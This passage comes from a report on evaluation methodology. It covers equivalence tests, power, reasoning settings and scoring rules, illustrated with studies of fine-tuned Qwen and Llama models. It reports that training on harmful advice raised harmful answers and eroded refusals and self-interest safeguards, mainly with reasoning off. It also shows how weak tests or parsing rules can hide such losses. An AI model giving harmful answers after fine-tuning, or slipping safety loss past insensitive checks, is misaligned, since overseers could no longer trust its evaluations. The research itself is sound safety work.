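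Kaplan also reports the smallest change that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting. On the self-interest questions, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, but 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, because their answers varied more. On the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, because there were only 35 of them. Training on correct medical advice lowered Qwen's refusals of these requests by 31 points with reasoning off and by about 9 points with reasoning on. The 9-point drop was not significant, but a test this insensitive cannot show that the training was safe with reasoning on.

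An overall score can also hide a large change in one of its parts. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, harmful training lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the main study, because a result chosen for being large tends to shrink when the test is repeated.

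### A change that appears when reasoning is off

The same fine-tuned Qwen models gave very different results depending on whether they reasoned before answering. The table shows the change in acceptable answers to the self-interest questions relative to the model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on (points) | Reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
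| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With 75% harmful advice and reasoning on, the 90% interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the result would pass an equivalence test at a margin of 5 points. The tightest margin that passes is 2.9 points. Kaplan uses 5 points as a reference value but acknowledges not having set it as a margin before measuring. With reasoning off, the same model's acceptable answers fell by 30 points, and its share of harmful answers to new medical questions rose from 2% to 42%.

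The result with reasoning on is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Kaplan measured the two models on different servers, and adding a 3-point server difference to the interval would take it past 5 points. In a later experiment on a single server, with reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens, the loss was 4.4 points and statistically significant. In the main experiment, Kaplan also discarded replies that ran out of space and asked again, which may have removed some of the worst cases. The main finding still holds, because a 30-point loss is far larger than any of these effects.

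Even 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss at 75% from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning mainly affected direct answers, because its examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning restores the effect of the model's original safety training. The evidence comes from two small models, and most of the fine-tuned versions were trained only once.

An equivalence claim made with reasoning on would have been correct, but it would have applied only to that setting. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. A developer who wants to promise that fine-tuning has not changed a model's behaviour therefore needs equivalence tests to pass in every setting that users can choose.

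### A scoring rule worth 33 points

A comparison can be unfair even when the same software scores both conditions. A common evaluation package offers two rules for finding the final answer in a model's response to a maths problem. The strict rule accepts a number only if it comes immediately after a marker, so it rejected answers in which a small Qwen model had written a dollar sign before the number. When Singh switched to a more flexible rule, accuracy on 1,000 problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same responses.

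Null comparisons would not reveal this fault, because the strict rule would reject the same kind of answer in both runs. The rule could also produce a false difference between two prompts. If one prompt led the model to leave out the dollar sign, accuracy could rise by more than 30 points with no improvement in arithmetic.

A bad rule can also make equivalence easier to show. The strict rule could not parse 617 of the 1,000 responses. If it rejected the same 617 under both conditions, the comparison would miss any changes among them. A true loss of 4 points, spread evenly across the questions, would then appear as a loss of about 1.5 points and might pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. An evaluator should report how many responses the rule could not parse under each condition and check some of them by hand.

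### What a report should contain

Singh proposes that every claim of equivalence include five things. The table applies them to the worked example.

| What to report | Entry for the two prompts |
|---|---|
| Margin | 2 points in either direction, set before the run |
| Paired equivalence test | Accuracy 0.5 points lower under B; 90% interval −1.63 to +0.63; p = 0.015; equivalent |
| Discordance | 190 of 2,000 questions (9.5%): 100 right only under A, 90 right only under B |
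| Sample size | 2,000 questions, compared with 2,034 for 80% power if there is no true difference |
| Per-item results | A file giving each question's identifier and its score under both prompts |

All of these except the margin come from a run the evaluator has already done. The test itself is easy to leave out. Singh's own illustration of the standard gives a 95% interval from −2.24 to +1.34 points at a margin of 2, but no TOST result. TOST uses the 90% interval, which would be slightly narrower, so readers cannot tell from the reported interval whether the comparison passes.

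The report should also state the scoring rule and the conditions tested, including the reasoning setting. For a new or unusual metric, readers also need the results of a null comparison and a positive control.

The per-item results are the hardest part for outsiders to replace. The file is usually only a few megabytes, but it must identify the questions so that readers can link results across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* lacked that link. With linked results, a reader can apply a different margin, look for losses in particular subjects, or correct for related questions without running either model again.
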